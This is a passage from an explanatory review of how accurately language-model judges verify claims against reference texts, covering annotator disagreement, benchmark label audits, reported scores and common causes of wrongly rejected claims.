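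The argument for leniency is that writers leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in, so a judge that fills nothing in will misread them. Even the library notice relies on readers knowing the order of the days. Search is one use MacCartney suggests for automatic inference. Someone searching for people demonstrating against free trade would want to find a report of protesters chanting slogans against an agreement to drop trade barriers. Strictly speaking, those protesters might have liked free trade and disliked only that agreement, but a search engine that left out such reports for this reason would be useless.

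A strict rule can also make fair writing look dishonest. If a summary of the Harrow Bridge text says flood damage caused the closure, a strict judge gives it the same verdict as a summary that includes a made-up tram line. A person scoring the summaries would probably want to treat the two differently.

The right rule depends largely on how people will use a claim after the judge accepts it. A historian searching an archive for flood-damaged bridges would want to find the page about the Harrow Bridge, and can read it to see how good the evidence is. An engineer compiling statistics on flood-damaged bridges shouldn't count the Harrow Bridge without another source. The strict rule seems the safer default for claims that people will repeat without looking at the reference again.

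### How often people disagree

Manning's position depends on people roughly agreeing about what follows from a text, so that "as a human would" has one meaning. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five entailment datasets, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

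If people hold the same view and differ only through carelessness or caution, their ratings of whether a claim follows from a text should cluster around one value. If they fall into two camps, there should be two clusters, and new raters should split in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair of text and claim, fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could have more, and checked which better predicted the ratings they had set aside. Most pairs needed only one cluster. But 20% of the pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict those ratings. For one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

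In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. They compared single words, then sentences containing those words, then a full paragraph with a sentence, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the claim about picnicking was false, and a smaller group still thought it was open. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the extra variance. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation for people splitting into groups, but the evidence of such splits grew only between words and sentences, not between sentences and paragraphs.

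Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave these raters only brief instructions and a few examples because they wanted to know how people decide using their own judgment. Supporters of a precise definition can fairly reply that the raters disagreed because nobody had given them a rule.

Annotators with tighter instructions disagree too. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into almost 11,000 claims, an early version of the dataset now called AmbiFC. Annotators decided whether each section of a Wikipedia article supported a claim, refuted it or was neutral. The instructions ruled out world knowledge and outside sources. Fleiss's kappa was still 0.361, well below the 0.73 that Song and colleagues reported for VERISCORE.

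People disagreed most often over whether a passage was enough to support the claim, which is what a verify-claim judge has to decide. They split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248.

A better procedure could remove some of this disagreement. The annotators had to pick out sentences that were enough to persuade them, and some people are easier to persuade than others. Many of the claims also couldn't be judged without more context. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it.

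People also disagree about whether a claim follows when the text has more than one meaning. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents a dataset of such texts and attributes much of the variation in people's labels to ambiguity that individual annotators can recognise. When four people labelled the same 50 examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. A standard of support can't settle these cases by itself, because two people who both require strict proof can reach different verdicts if they read the sentence differently.

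### An audit of 1,749 labels

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with the labels people gave the same claims. If people disagree this often, some of those labels must be doubtful. Seo and colleagues looked for doubtful labels in a sample of 1,749 document-claim pairs from 14 benchmarks. About half of the pairs were labelled supported.

Four language models judged every pair under SAFE's rule and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the pairs, at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether each explanation covered the whole claim, matched the verdict, and used only sound steps. This left 344 pairs in which a model had disagreed with the label and given what looked like a good reason.

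Five of the researchers inspected these 344 pairs by hand, with two people on each pair. Each person decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and not debatable, they counted the benchmark's label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and not debatable, they counted the model as wrong. They classed all other pairs as ambiguous. In the first round the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs, so the team rechecked many of the disagreements for simple mistakes.

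Seo and colleagues classed 159 pairs as ambiguous, 117 as mislabelled and 68 as model errors. So when a model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label and the model gave a good argument for it, the model was clearly wrong only about a fifth of the time. They put the ambiguous pairs in one set, GrayFacts. They corrected the wrong labels and put the other 1,590 pairs in a second set, ClearFacts, which they used to compare judges.

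They also sorted the ambiguous pairs by the main cause of the doubt. The remaining 2.5% fit none of these four kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the document contains | What is claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | An account of a provocative fashion photographer called Richardson | *Terry* Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
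| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A betting company deleted a tweet and called it a joke that meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Knowledge: the claim depends on a fact from elsewhere | 20.1% | A table of the sounds of the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision | 10.1% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

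A more detailed rule would settle some of these cases. A developer could tell the judge to accept ordinary rounding, or to use specialist knowledge that any expert in the field would have. But no rule about how much to infer can settle whether "no offence was meant" is an apology, because people disagree about what apologising is.

The weight claim is hardly controversial, since 197.9 is "around 198" in normal usage. Its presence suggests that the annotators readily called claims debatable, and one cautious annotator could be enough to make a pair ambiguous. There may therefore be fewer than 159 hard cases among the 344.

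The design may also have favoured the models. Annotators read a model's explanation before deciding, and another model had already selected the explanations that looked sound. The instructions also encouraged annotators to ask ChatGPT for help, but warned them not to trust it fully. People who read a fluent argument for one answer may be more likely to agree with it.

The number of pairs counted as mislabelled also depends on the standard for support. Annotators were instructed to treat a claim as supported if the document stated or *implied* it, so a stricter team's rejection of a claim could look like a mistake even if it was correct under that team's own rule. Among the sample's summaries of CNN news stories, the audit raised the number of supported claims from 47 to 62 and cut the number of unsupported ones from 47 to 21, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. Some of the original labels were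 surely plain mistakes, but a more generous rule would also shift the numbers in this direction.

The ambiguous and mislabelled pairs together make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks, because they had changed the mix of claims before the audit. They had used a language model to filter out claims that were too vague to verify (about 42% of the total), removed another 3% that nearly copied the document, and balanced the labels. Vague claims would probably have raised the share of ambiguous pairs, and copied ones would have lowered it, so the rate in the original benchmarks could be higher or lower. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 pairs in the sample by hand, and some may have wrong labels that all four models happened to agree with.

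### When is a verdict an error?

Some verdicts are wrong under any reasonable standard, strict or lenient. In one pair that Seo and colleagues examined, the document listed the results of a malaria vaccine trial, and the claim gave the difference in infection rates between the two groups as 0.643. GPT-4o counted 13 people in the vaccine group instead of 14, got 0.615, and rejected the correct claim.

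Other cases are less clear than their labels suggest. A transcript of a council meeting recorded that a motion had carried, with supportive comments and no sign of opposition. The model o3-mini accepted the claim that the council had approved the motion unanimously. Seo and colleagues class this as a model error but the betting company's apology as ambiguous, although in both cases the model treated a likely interpretation of the text as established. Readers might accept both claims or neither, depending on how strict they are.

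A judge can lose points without making any mistakes by its own rule if the annotators used a different rule. Suppose a test has 100 claims, and annotators who followed the textual entailment definition labelled 60 as supported. Ten of those 60 resemble the damage claim. A judge whose prompt requires strict deduction accepts the other 50 and rejects everything else. Its measured sensitivity is 50/60, or 83%, and all ten of its "false negatives" are disagreements about the rule. Improving the model wouldn't remove them, so the developer would have to change the prompt or relabel the claims.

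Jeon and colleagues' five judges differed widely when given the same prompt, and models also differ widely on GrayFacts. With the few-shot prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 37.5% of the claims that depended on outside knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 71.9%. Switching models can therefore change which claims count as following from the text, even if the prompt stays the same.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose that a system predict how readers would divide on such cases, instead of giving each a single label, and that each application decide what to do about claims that split opinion. This suits the damage claim well, since "most readers would accept this, but a sizeable minority would not" is more informative than either verdict. However, it requires collecting dozens of ratings for every test claim. Seo and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less work. On GrayFacts they report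 how often each judge accepts the debatable claims, and note that neither a high rate nor a low one is better.

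## How accurate are today's judges?

On carefully checked test sets, the best judges give the wrong verdict on roughly one claim in ten. They do worse when a claim needs calculation or several steps of reasoning. The most detailed scores are for models that are now at least one generation old.

Researchers who test judges against human labels mostly report macro F1 or *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of supported claims the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A judge that accepts 95% of supported claims but rejects only 50% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Random guessing scores about 50% on either measure if the test has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

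### What the tests contain

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 older datasets. Most of its claims come from text that language models wrote, such as summaries of news stories and meetings, or chatbot answers based on retrieved documents. SciFact pairs claims from scientific papers with research abstracts to check them against. Checking HoVer's claims requires *multi-hop reasoning*, which means combining facts from several places. To check a claim that a bridge's architect came from a certain town, a judge might need one Wikipedia article that names the architect and another that says where the architect was born.

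*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) is meant to be a harder test. It has 733 claims from nine datasets in finance, law, medicine and other fields. The references average about 3,500 tokens, and many include tables. Some of the datasets had only questions with correct answers, so the researchers made false claims from wrong answers that language models had given. Such claims tend to be plausible because they come from mistakes that models actually made.

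Jacovi and colleagues then picked the hardest cases from about 7,000 candidates. They looked for claims that two models got wrong without seeing the reference, which suggests nobody can guess the answer from the wording or memory. They also looked for claims on which the two models disagreed. Models scored 3 to 7 points lower on this selection than on a random one. The best judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a macro F1 of 68.9 when it reasoned step by step. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as guessing.

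### Scores on ClearFacts

Seo and colleagues built ClearFacts from claims in all four benchmarks, correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest on it, with a macro F1 of 85.4 when given no solved examples and 88.7 when given nine. Even with nine examples, it got about 11 verdicts in 100 wrong.

Adding examples to the prompt helped 12 of 13 models by one count in the paper and 11 of 12 by another. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, rose from 78.1 to 84.8. The exception was probably Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 81.2 with and without examples. Part of the gain may come from the written rule, which also differed between the two prompts. But when Jacovi and colleagues tried several few-shot prompts on CoverBench, none worked, probably because the references are so long.

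| Judge | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, few-shot | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, few-shot | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, few-shot | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, few-shot | 79.3 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 68.5 | 81.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |

The overall scores are not averages of the other columns, because the F1 of a whole dataset is not the average of the F1 scores of its parts. The SciFact column covers only 89 claims, so one verdict changes a score by about a point.

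MiniCheck 7B is a trained verifier from the group that compiled LLM-AggreFact, and it beats two much larger models on that benchmark. Its LLM-AggreFact score alone would not predict its result on CoverBench, where it scores 59.3, much closer to guessing than to o1's 75.1.

All these scores also depend on how Seo and colleagues cleaned the labels. Without examples, o1 scored 72.7 before the cleaning and 85.4 after it. The other models gained between 8 and 12 points, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Before the cleaning, wrong labels caused some correct verdicts to be counted as errors. The cleaned test leaves out the debatable claims that a judge would meet in practice, and its scores may also be too high because any wrong label that no model disputed is still in it.

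Seo and colleagues also scored the judges on the debatable claims, using the original labels. The macro F1 was 9.4 for o1, far below guessing, and 13.5 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are this low largely because the set contains only claims whose labels a strong model had disputed, so similar models were bound to do badly.

### Newer models

The models in ClearFacts date from 2024 and early 2025. There is less evidence about later judges, and much of it comes from studies of other questions.

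*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tests AI assistants that help groups of people. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, to check whether each assistant's answer meets a list of criteria. Some are grounding criteria, which require the answer to state a particular fact, so the fact is the claim and the answer is the reference. Three annotators also judged 351 grounding criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none that most annotators had rejected (100% specificity), but it missed roughly 50 of the 150 that most had accepted (67% sensitivity). In these missed cases, the answer had usually stated the fact in different words.

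The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 86% of these criteria, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 85%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because annotators match the majority more often than they match each other. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. Pairwise agreement of 85% therefore means that the annotators split on 22.5% of the criteria, and that the average annotator matched the majority 92.5% of the time. That figure is slightly too high for a fair comparison with the judge, since each annotator's own vote helps to decide the majority. The comparable figure for a person probably lies between 85% and 92.5%, which would make the judge slightly worse than a typical annotator.

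*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a judge that also leans toward rejection. In one test, models answer questions about images, and the judge checks whether each answer includes the essential facts from a list. The judge agreed with people on 64.2% of the answers they said covered most of the facts, and on 82.6% of the answers they said did not. Its macro F1 was 72.3.

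The same leaderboard includes FACTS Grounding, which measures how well models write answers that stick to a document, not how well they judge such answers. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. These are the percentages of answers that automatic judges passed, so any errors by the judges affect the scores.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten models as judges on 2,700 claims from nine of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Five were older, such as GPT-4o, and five were newer, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hsiao also tried a longer prompt that warned the judge against overconfidence and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. This prompt made the older models less accurate, while the newer ones stayed about as accurate as before.

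The longer prompt also made the judges' stated confidence more reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap between its confidence and the share of claims that were supported fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Results about prompts from one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next, including the result that solved examples help on ClearFacts.

### Patient records

Many people want to use judges in fields where checking a claim takes expert knowledge. Chung and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this kind with VeriFact. They took 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Doctors wrote some of the summaries and a language model wrote the others. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's records, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. Additional physicians settled the 478 cases where the three disagreed.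 In all, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels.

The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, which saw up to 50 facts that a search had found in the patient's records. These were its best results on the machine-written summaries:

| | Whole sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and clinicians' majority agree | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Two clinicians agree | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| One clinician and the majority agree (estimate) | 92% | 94% |

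Chung and colleagues compare the first two rows and suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician. But their comparison has the same flaw as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third row gives an estimate from the same arithmetic as before, ignoring the few statements on which all three clinicians gave different verdicts. By this estimate, VeriFact is about level with a clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The estimate favours the clinicians a little, for the reason given above, but VeriFact's figures come from the best of many settings that the researchers tried on the same data, which favours VeriFact.

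High agreement was also easier to reach on these summaries because the records supported most of their statements, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would have done well. The doctors' own summaries were a harder test because the records supported fewer of their statements. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes that were missing from the dataset. This helps explain why merging the two negative labels raised the judge's agreement on the doctors' summaries to only about 79%.

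### Peer reviews

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that reviewers make about scientific papers, such as "The authors did not compare their method with X". The 800 claims came from reviews of 84 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. Each claim was labelled supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Two annotators trained in computer science labelled 300 of the claims by hand, with a kappa of about 0.96.

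The benchmark's labels came from two language models, with a person deciding whenever the models disagreed. The 90.3% in the study's abstract is how often those labels agreed with the human labels, not how accurate a judge was. Judges that had to check the same 300 claims against the paper were right at most 38% of the time, while answering "partially supported" every time would have scored 36%.

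The low score partly reflects a mismatch between the labels and the task. The 300 claims come from a set of 800 whose labels depend on the discussion between reviewers and authors, such as whether the authors admitted a criticism was right, but the judges saw only the paper. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues relabelled all 800 claims from the papers alone, the new labels matched the old ones on only 175 (22%). A judge could therefore read a paper correctly and still disagree with the original label. On the new labels, the best result was 51%, which is still poor, though four labels leave more room for error than two.

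The judges did much better on 500 claims taken from the papers, all of which should count as supported. The best one, o4-mini, accepted 90.4%. In 83 of 150 errors examined, 30 from each of five judges, the judge had the right passage but did not call the claim supported because some detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. In another 54, the search had failed to find the passage, so the judge was right to reject the claim based on the text it was given. The other 13 outputs contained no readable verdict.

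### What kind of reasoning do the tests require?

A high score is less impressive if most claims in a test nearly repeat the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, looked for this problem in LLM-AggreFact. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 30,400 of its claims and write out its reasoning each time. About a fifth of the verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's labels, and the researchers removed these, leaving 24,100. They read 1,000 of the explanations and sorted them into six kinds:

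| Kind of reasoning | What the judge does | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | Finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim | The most common kind by far |
| Nuance and implication | Relies on context or on something implied | Much less common |
| Absence of evidence | Finds that the reference lacks the information | From under 1% to over 70%, depending on the dataset |
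| Synthesis | Combines information from several places | About half of cases in one dataset of news summaries, much less overall |
| Scope mismatch | Notices that the claim is broader or narrower than the reference | More prominent in two of the nine datasets |
| Step-by-step checking | Checks each part of a procedure or sequence | At most about 0.9% in any dataset |

The study's count for direct extraction, 27,988, is larger than the number of explanations left after filtering, so it can't be used to calculate an exact share. The count may include the removed cases, or some explanations may count more than once.

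Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores on LLM-AggreFact mostly reflect an ability to find and match relevant passages. Their filter probably exaggerates this, because it removed claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong or whose labels were doubtful, and many of those would have needed harder reasoning. The explanations also show only how one model reached its verdict, and another model might have needed more or fewer steps for the same claim.

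MiniCheck's results still suggest that the researchers are broadly right, since it scores well on LLM-AggreFact and poorly on CoverBench. They also give an example where matching fails. The reference gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, the claim gives it as 100°C, and MiniCheck 7B wrongly rejected the claim. A much smaller verifier that they had trained to reason first accepted it, although its reasoning included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F.

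That small verifier made different mistakes on different material. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was accepting claims that only shared words with the reference. On SciFact, 41.4% of its errors came from being too cautious, and on mathematical claims, 43.2% came from bad arithmetic. Larger models may have other weaknesses, but a judge's score on news summaries is a poor guide to how it will do on company accounts.

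### When two judges disagree

Outside a benchmark, there are usually no correct labels to compare a judge with. Some researchers use two judges instead and look at how often they agree. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did this in an audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from comments on the discussion site Reddit. They split some of the answers into single claims and had MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4o-mini check 2,000 of them against users' comments. MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini found 11.0%. Both judges rejected 8.7%, and at least one of them rejected 31.1%. In numbers of claims, that gives:

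| | GPT-4o-mini accepts | GPT-4o-mini rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniCheck accepts** | 1,378 | 46 |
| **MiniCheck rejects** | 402 | 174 |

The judges agreed on 1,552 claims, or 77.6%. But both accepted most claims, so they would often have agreed by chance. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would still have accepted 71.2% × 89.0% of the claims and rejected 28.8% × 11.0%, for a total agreement of 66.5%. Kappa measures how far the judges got from chance toward perfect agreement:

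kappa = (0.776 − 0.665) ÷ (1 − 0.665) = 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which is moderate agreement, when the judges compared claims with comments that the answer quoted. For comments that the tool had retrieved but not shown to the user, kappa was 0.09, so the judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, because chance agreement is then very high. A low kappa shows that raw agreement overstates how much two judges agree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

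The true share of unsupported claims may fall outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, because both judges can make the same mistake. Each judge checked a claim against three groups of comments separately, and a claim counted as unsupported only if it failed all three checks. If a claim's support was spread across two groups, both judges could have wrongly rejected it. Each judge also had three chances to accept an unsupported claim. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of such claims in a single check would accept about 14% over three independent checks.

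The two judges gave opposite verdicts on 448 claims. If each claim has one correct verdict, one judge was wrong on each of these claims, so at least one judge made 224 or more errors, an error rate of 11.2% or higher. Goyal and colleagues sensibly treat neither judge as correct. They put more trust in comparisons between topics, since both judges found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance (37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini). But both judges could be wrong about finance if financial claims are harder for them to check.

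To estimate the true rate, people would have to label some of the claims by hand, preferably a sample from all four cells of the table, with each cell weighted by its size. Labelling only the 448 disputed claims would show which judge is right more often, but it would miss the mistakes that both judges made.

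## Why do judges reject claims that a reader would reasonably infer?

Judges reject some supported claims even when they see the supporting text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Language models rejected 43% of the supported claims when they saw only the claim, and still rejected 15% when they also saw the source document. Some of these rejections are plain mistakes, but Seo and colleagues' audit of similar claims suggests that others come from wrong labels or from disagreement about what counts as support.

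### Two rejections about one bridge

Suppose a judge rejects both the claim that the Harrow Bridge reopened in 1970 and the claim that the flood damaged it, giving the same reason each time: "The reference does not mention this."

| | It reopened in 1970. | The flood damaged it. |
|---|---|---|
| What the reference states | It closed in March 1968 and reopened two years later | It closed for repairs a week after the flood |
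| What a reader has to add | 1968 + 2 = 1970 | The repairs were for flood damage |
| Kind of addition | Arithmetic | A new fact about the bridge |

The reason is accurate for both claims, since neither appears in the text, but it doesn't justify rejecting the reopening claim. Under the prompt, the judge should accept whatever a reader can deduce, and deducing this claim takes only simple arithmetic. A judge could reject it because "two years" might mean 21 months, but reading that literally would also mean rejecting many ordinary paraphrases.

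To accept the damage claim, the reader has to assume a fact about this particular bridge that the reference does not establish. The solved example about Ana Price and the tackle shows that the judge should reject unstated causes, so this rejection is correct under the original prompt.

A reader can check a rejection by writing down what must be added to the reference for the claim to follow. If the addition is arithmetic, a fact about the calendar or the meaning of a word, the judge has made a mistake. If it is new information about the subject, whether the rejection is correct depends on how much inference the rule allows.

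### Six causes

These invented examples show six common reasons for rejecting a supported claim:

| Cause | Reference | Claim | The judge's bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts only what the text states | The bridge closed in March 1968 and reopened two years later. | The bridge was closed at Christmas 1968. | The reference does not mention Christmas. |
| The text leaves out bridging knowledge | The bridge crosses the Seine in central Paris. | The bridge is in France. | The reference does not mention France. |
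| The support is in several sentences | Tom Hale designed the bridge. [...] Hale was born in Leeds. | The bridge's designer was born in Leeds. | No sentence gives the designer's birthplace. |
| The claim needs a calculation or conversion | The bridge is 2 kilometres long. | The bridge is more than a mile long. | The reference gives no length in miles. |
| The claim uses another word or name | The council banned lorries from the bridge. | The council banned trucks from the bridge. | The reference is about lorries. |
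| The claim rounds a number | The repairs cost £1.98 million. | The repairs cost about £2 million. | The reference gives a different figure. |

A judge that looks for the claim's own words would get all six wrong. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found that this word matching caused more than half of the errors they examined when judges had to recognise claims taken from scientific papers.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced such failures through a whole fact-checking system. The judge was a small open Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They tested the system on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with web evidence. Annotators had labelled 215 of the claims supported or refuted. When the evidence was easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 of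 these 215, even though in 33 of those cases the judge had all the evidence the annotators had marked.

In 18 of these 33 cases, automatic rules had overridden the judge. In the other 15, the judge itself had left the claim undecided, and the researchers sorted these by cause with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Five depended on whether one stated property ruled out another. In four, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fake news site, but the judge required evidence about the event. Four needed a calculation or evaluation, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. The last two were oddly worded, with "started living" in place of "was born".

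Many of these 15 answers would do no harm in a verify-claim check, where "refuted" and "not enough information" both count as false. The judge's caution was also sometimes reasonable. For example, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the judge did not accept that this ruled out horror. A film can be both, as *Alien* is. The cases are still informative, because a judge that doesn't divide two numbers to refute a percentage probably won't do so to support one.

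A system can reject a supported claim when the support is spread across a text. This happened in two of the 18 overridden verdicts. In each case, two passages together supported the claim, and the judge correctly accepted it. But the judge had marked each passage as only partial support, and a rule that required at least one fully supporting passage reversed the verdict. A judge can make the same mistake without that rule if it compares the claim with one sentence at a time.

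Some judges don't attempt the calculation that a claim requires, as in the percentage cases, and others get it wrong, as GPT-4o did when it miscounted the infections in a vaccine trial. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, which helps explain the low scores that Jacovi and colleagues found on CoverBench.

When GPT-5.6 Sol checked the answers of AI assistants, it missed facts mostly because they were reworded. Whether a rounded figure is acceptable depends largely on the claim's exact wording. "About £2 million" fairly describes £1.98 million. "£2 million" without "about" would be acceptable in conversation but perhaps not in financial accounts.

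Prompts can discourage a judge from using bridging knowledge. Many include an instruction to use no outside knowledge, which nobody can follow literally, since reading a text requires knowing what its words mean. A judge that tries may reject the claim that a bridge is in France when the reference text gives its location only as Paris.

A larger model isn't necessarily less cautious. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence, the models answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported or refuted claims. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least often, for 17 claims, while the 27-billion and 122-billion versions did so for 37 and 28. The researchers had not checked whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some of these answers may have been right. At least seven of the ten models missed the same 26 claims, so a majority vote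 would not have corrected those.

### Two datasets that label the middle ground

Some datasets separately label content that the source doesn't state but that a reader might accept. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six language models, which had to answer everyday questions, describe local businesses and summarise news using only the material supplied. Annotators marked 14,289 stretches of text as hallucinated. They added the label *implicit_true* to information that the source didn't mention but that might well be true, such as the name of a local officer or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards.

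This mark covers 1,928 of the hallucinated stretches, or 13.5%. It is much more common in answers to questions (29%) than in descriptions of businesses (10%) or news summaries (8%), perhaps because models have learned a lot about everyday topics and add it unprompted.

A verify-claim judge should reject most of this content, because nobody can deduce an officer's name from a text that leaves it out. Niu and colleagues also count it as hallucinated. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. The extra mark lets other researchers choose not to count this content as hallucinated.

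Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, come closer to the kind of inference in the damage claim. They had people annotate 660 summaries, in which ten models each summarised the same 66 passages. They chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors, so the collection is harder than a normal sample. The annotators could mark three kinds of hallucination:

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary | Share of summaries |
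|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but acceptable to a reader because knowledge, common sense or logic supports it | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. | 10% |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. | 10% |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | I ordered a pizza. | The pizza is yummy. | 56% |

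The shares count each summary once, under its worst label, and the remaining 23% of the summaries had no hallucination.

The benign class mixes claims that a verify-claim judge should treat differently. "Joe Biden was in Japan" adds only a very well-known first name to its passage, so the judge should probably accept it. Another claim, that a university has a diverse student body, is a reasonable inference from a passage that gives 23% minority students and international students from 90 nations, though "diverse" is partly a matter of opinion. A third infers "Overeating causes obesity" from "I ate a lot for lunch", which doesn't support it. A judge that rejects every benign claim therefore makes some false negative errors, but fewer than the number of claims in the class.

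Annotators also found benign and questionable summaries hard to classify. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.58 when benign summaries counted as consistent and questionable ones formed a separate class.

Automatic detectors made opposite errors on the two datasets. In RAGTruth's tests, GPT-4-turbo flagged 97.9% of the responses that contained a hallucination, but 53.1% of the responses it flagged had none, according to the annotators. On the business descriptions, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, roughly what it would have scored by flagging everything. Part of the reason is that these tests judge whole responses, so a detector that wrongly rejects one supported statement gets the entire response wrong.

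On FaithBench, where benign summaries counted as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinated, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% and a macro F1 of 40.8. Given the mix of labels, these scores imply that it caught only about a sixth of the hallucinated summaries and passed nearly all the acceptable ones, so excessive strictness doesn't explain its low scores.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a far better result for GPT-4o, a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on FaithBench with a method called FaithJudge. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% at its high reasoning setting. Much of GPT-4o's gain presumably came from how the researchers used it, since the model was nominally the same.

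### Checking stated and inferred claims separately

If judges have trouble with inference, one option is to pick out the claims that need it and check them by another method. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and labels each one *extractive* if a passage directly supports or refutes it, or *inferential* if it needs some reasoning. The system skips opinions and general truths that aren't about the subject of the text.

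Two small trained verifiers check each extractive claim, and the system rejects the claim only if both verifiers reject it. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o lists the facts that would connect the text to the claim and judges whether they are enough. It then writes out the argument in numbered steps and checks each one. A summary passes only if all its claims pass.

The prompts let GPT-4o add background facts from arithmetic, the calendar, definitions and geography, but no new facts about the subject. For example, if the text dates the first synthesis of aspirin to 1897 and the claim is that this happened over a century ago, the model may add that the current year is 2025. For the Harrow Bridge, this rule allows the calculation that gives 1970, but not adding a cause for the repairs. Another instruction, "Don't be pedantic", might still lead the judge to accept the damage claim.

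HalluTree's average balanced accuracy over five datasets was 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt and 76.1% for MiniCheck 7B. Oomen and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two kinds of claim. They do report what happened when they sent every claim down the same route:

| Dataset | Inferential claims | Both routes | Extractive route only | Inferential route only |
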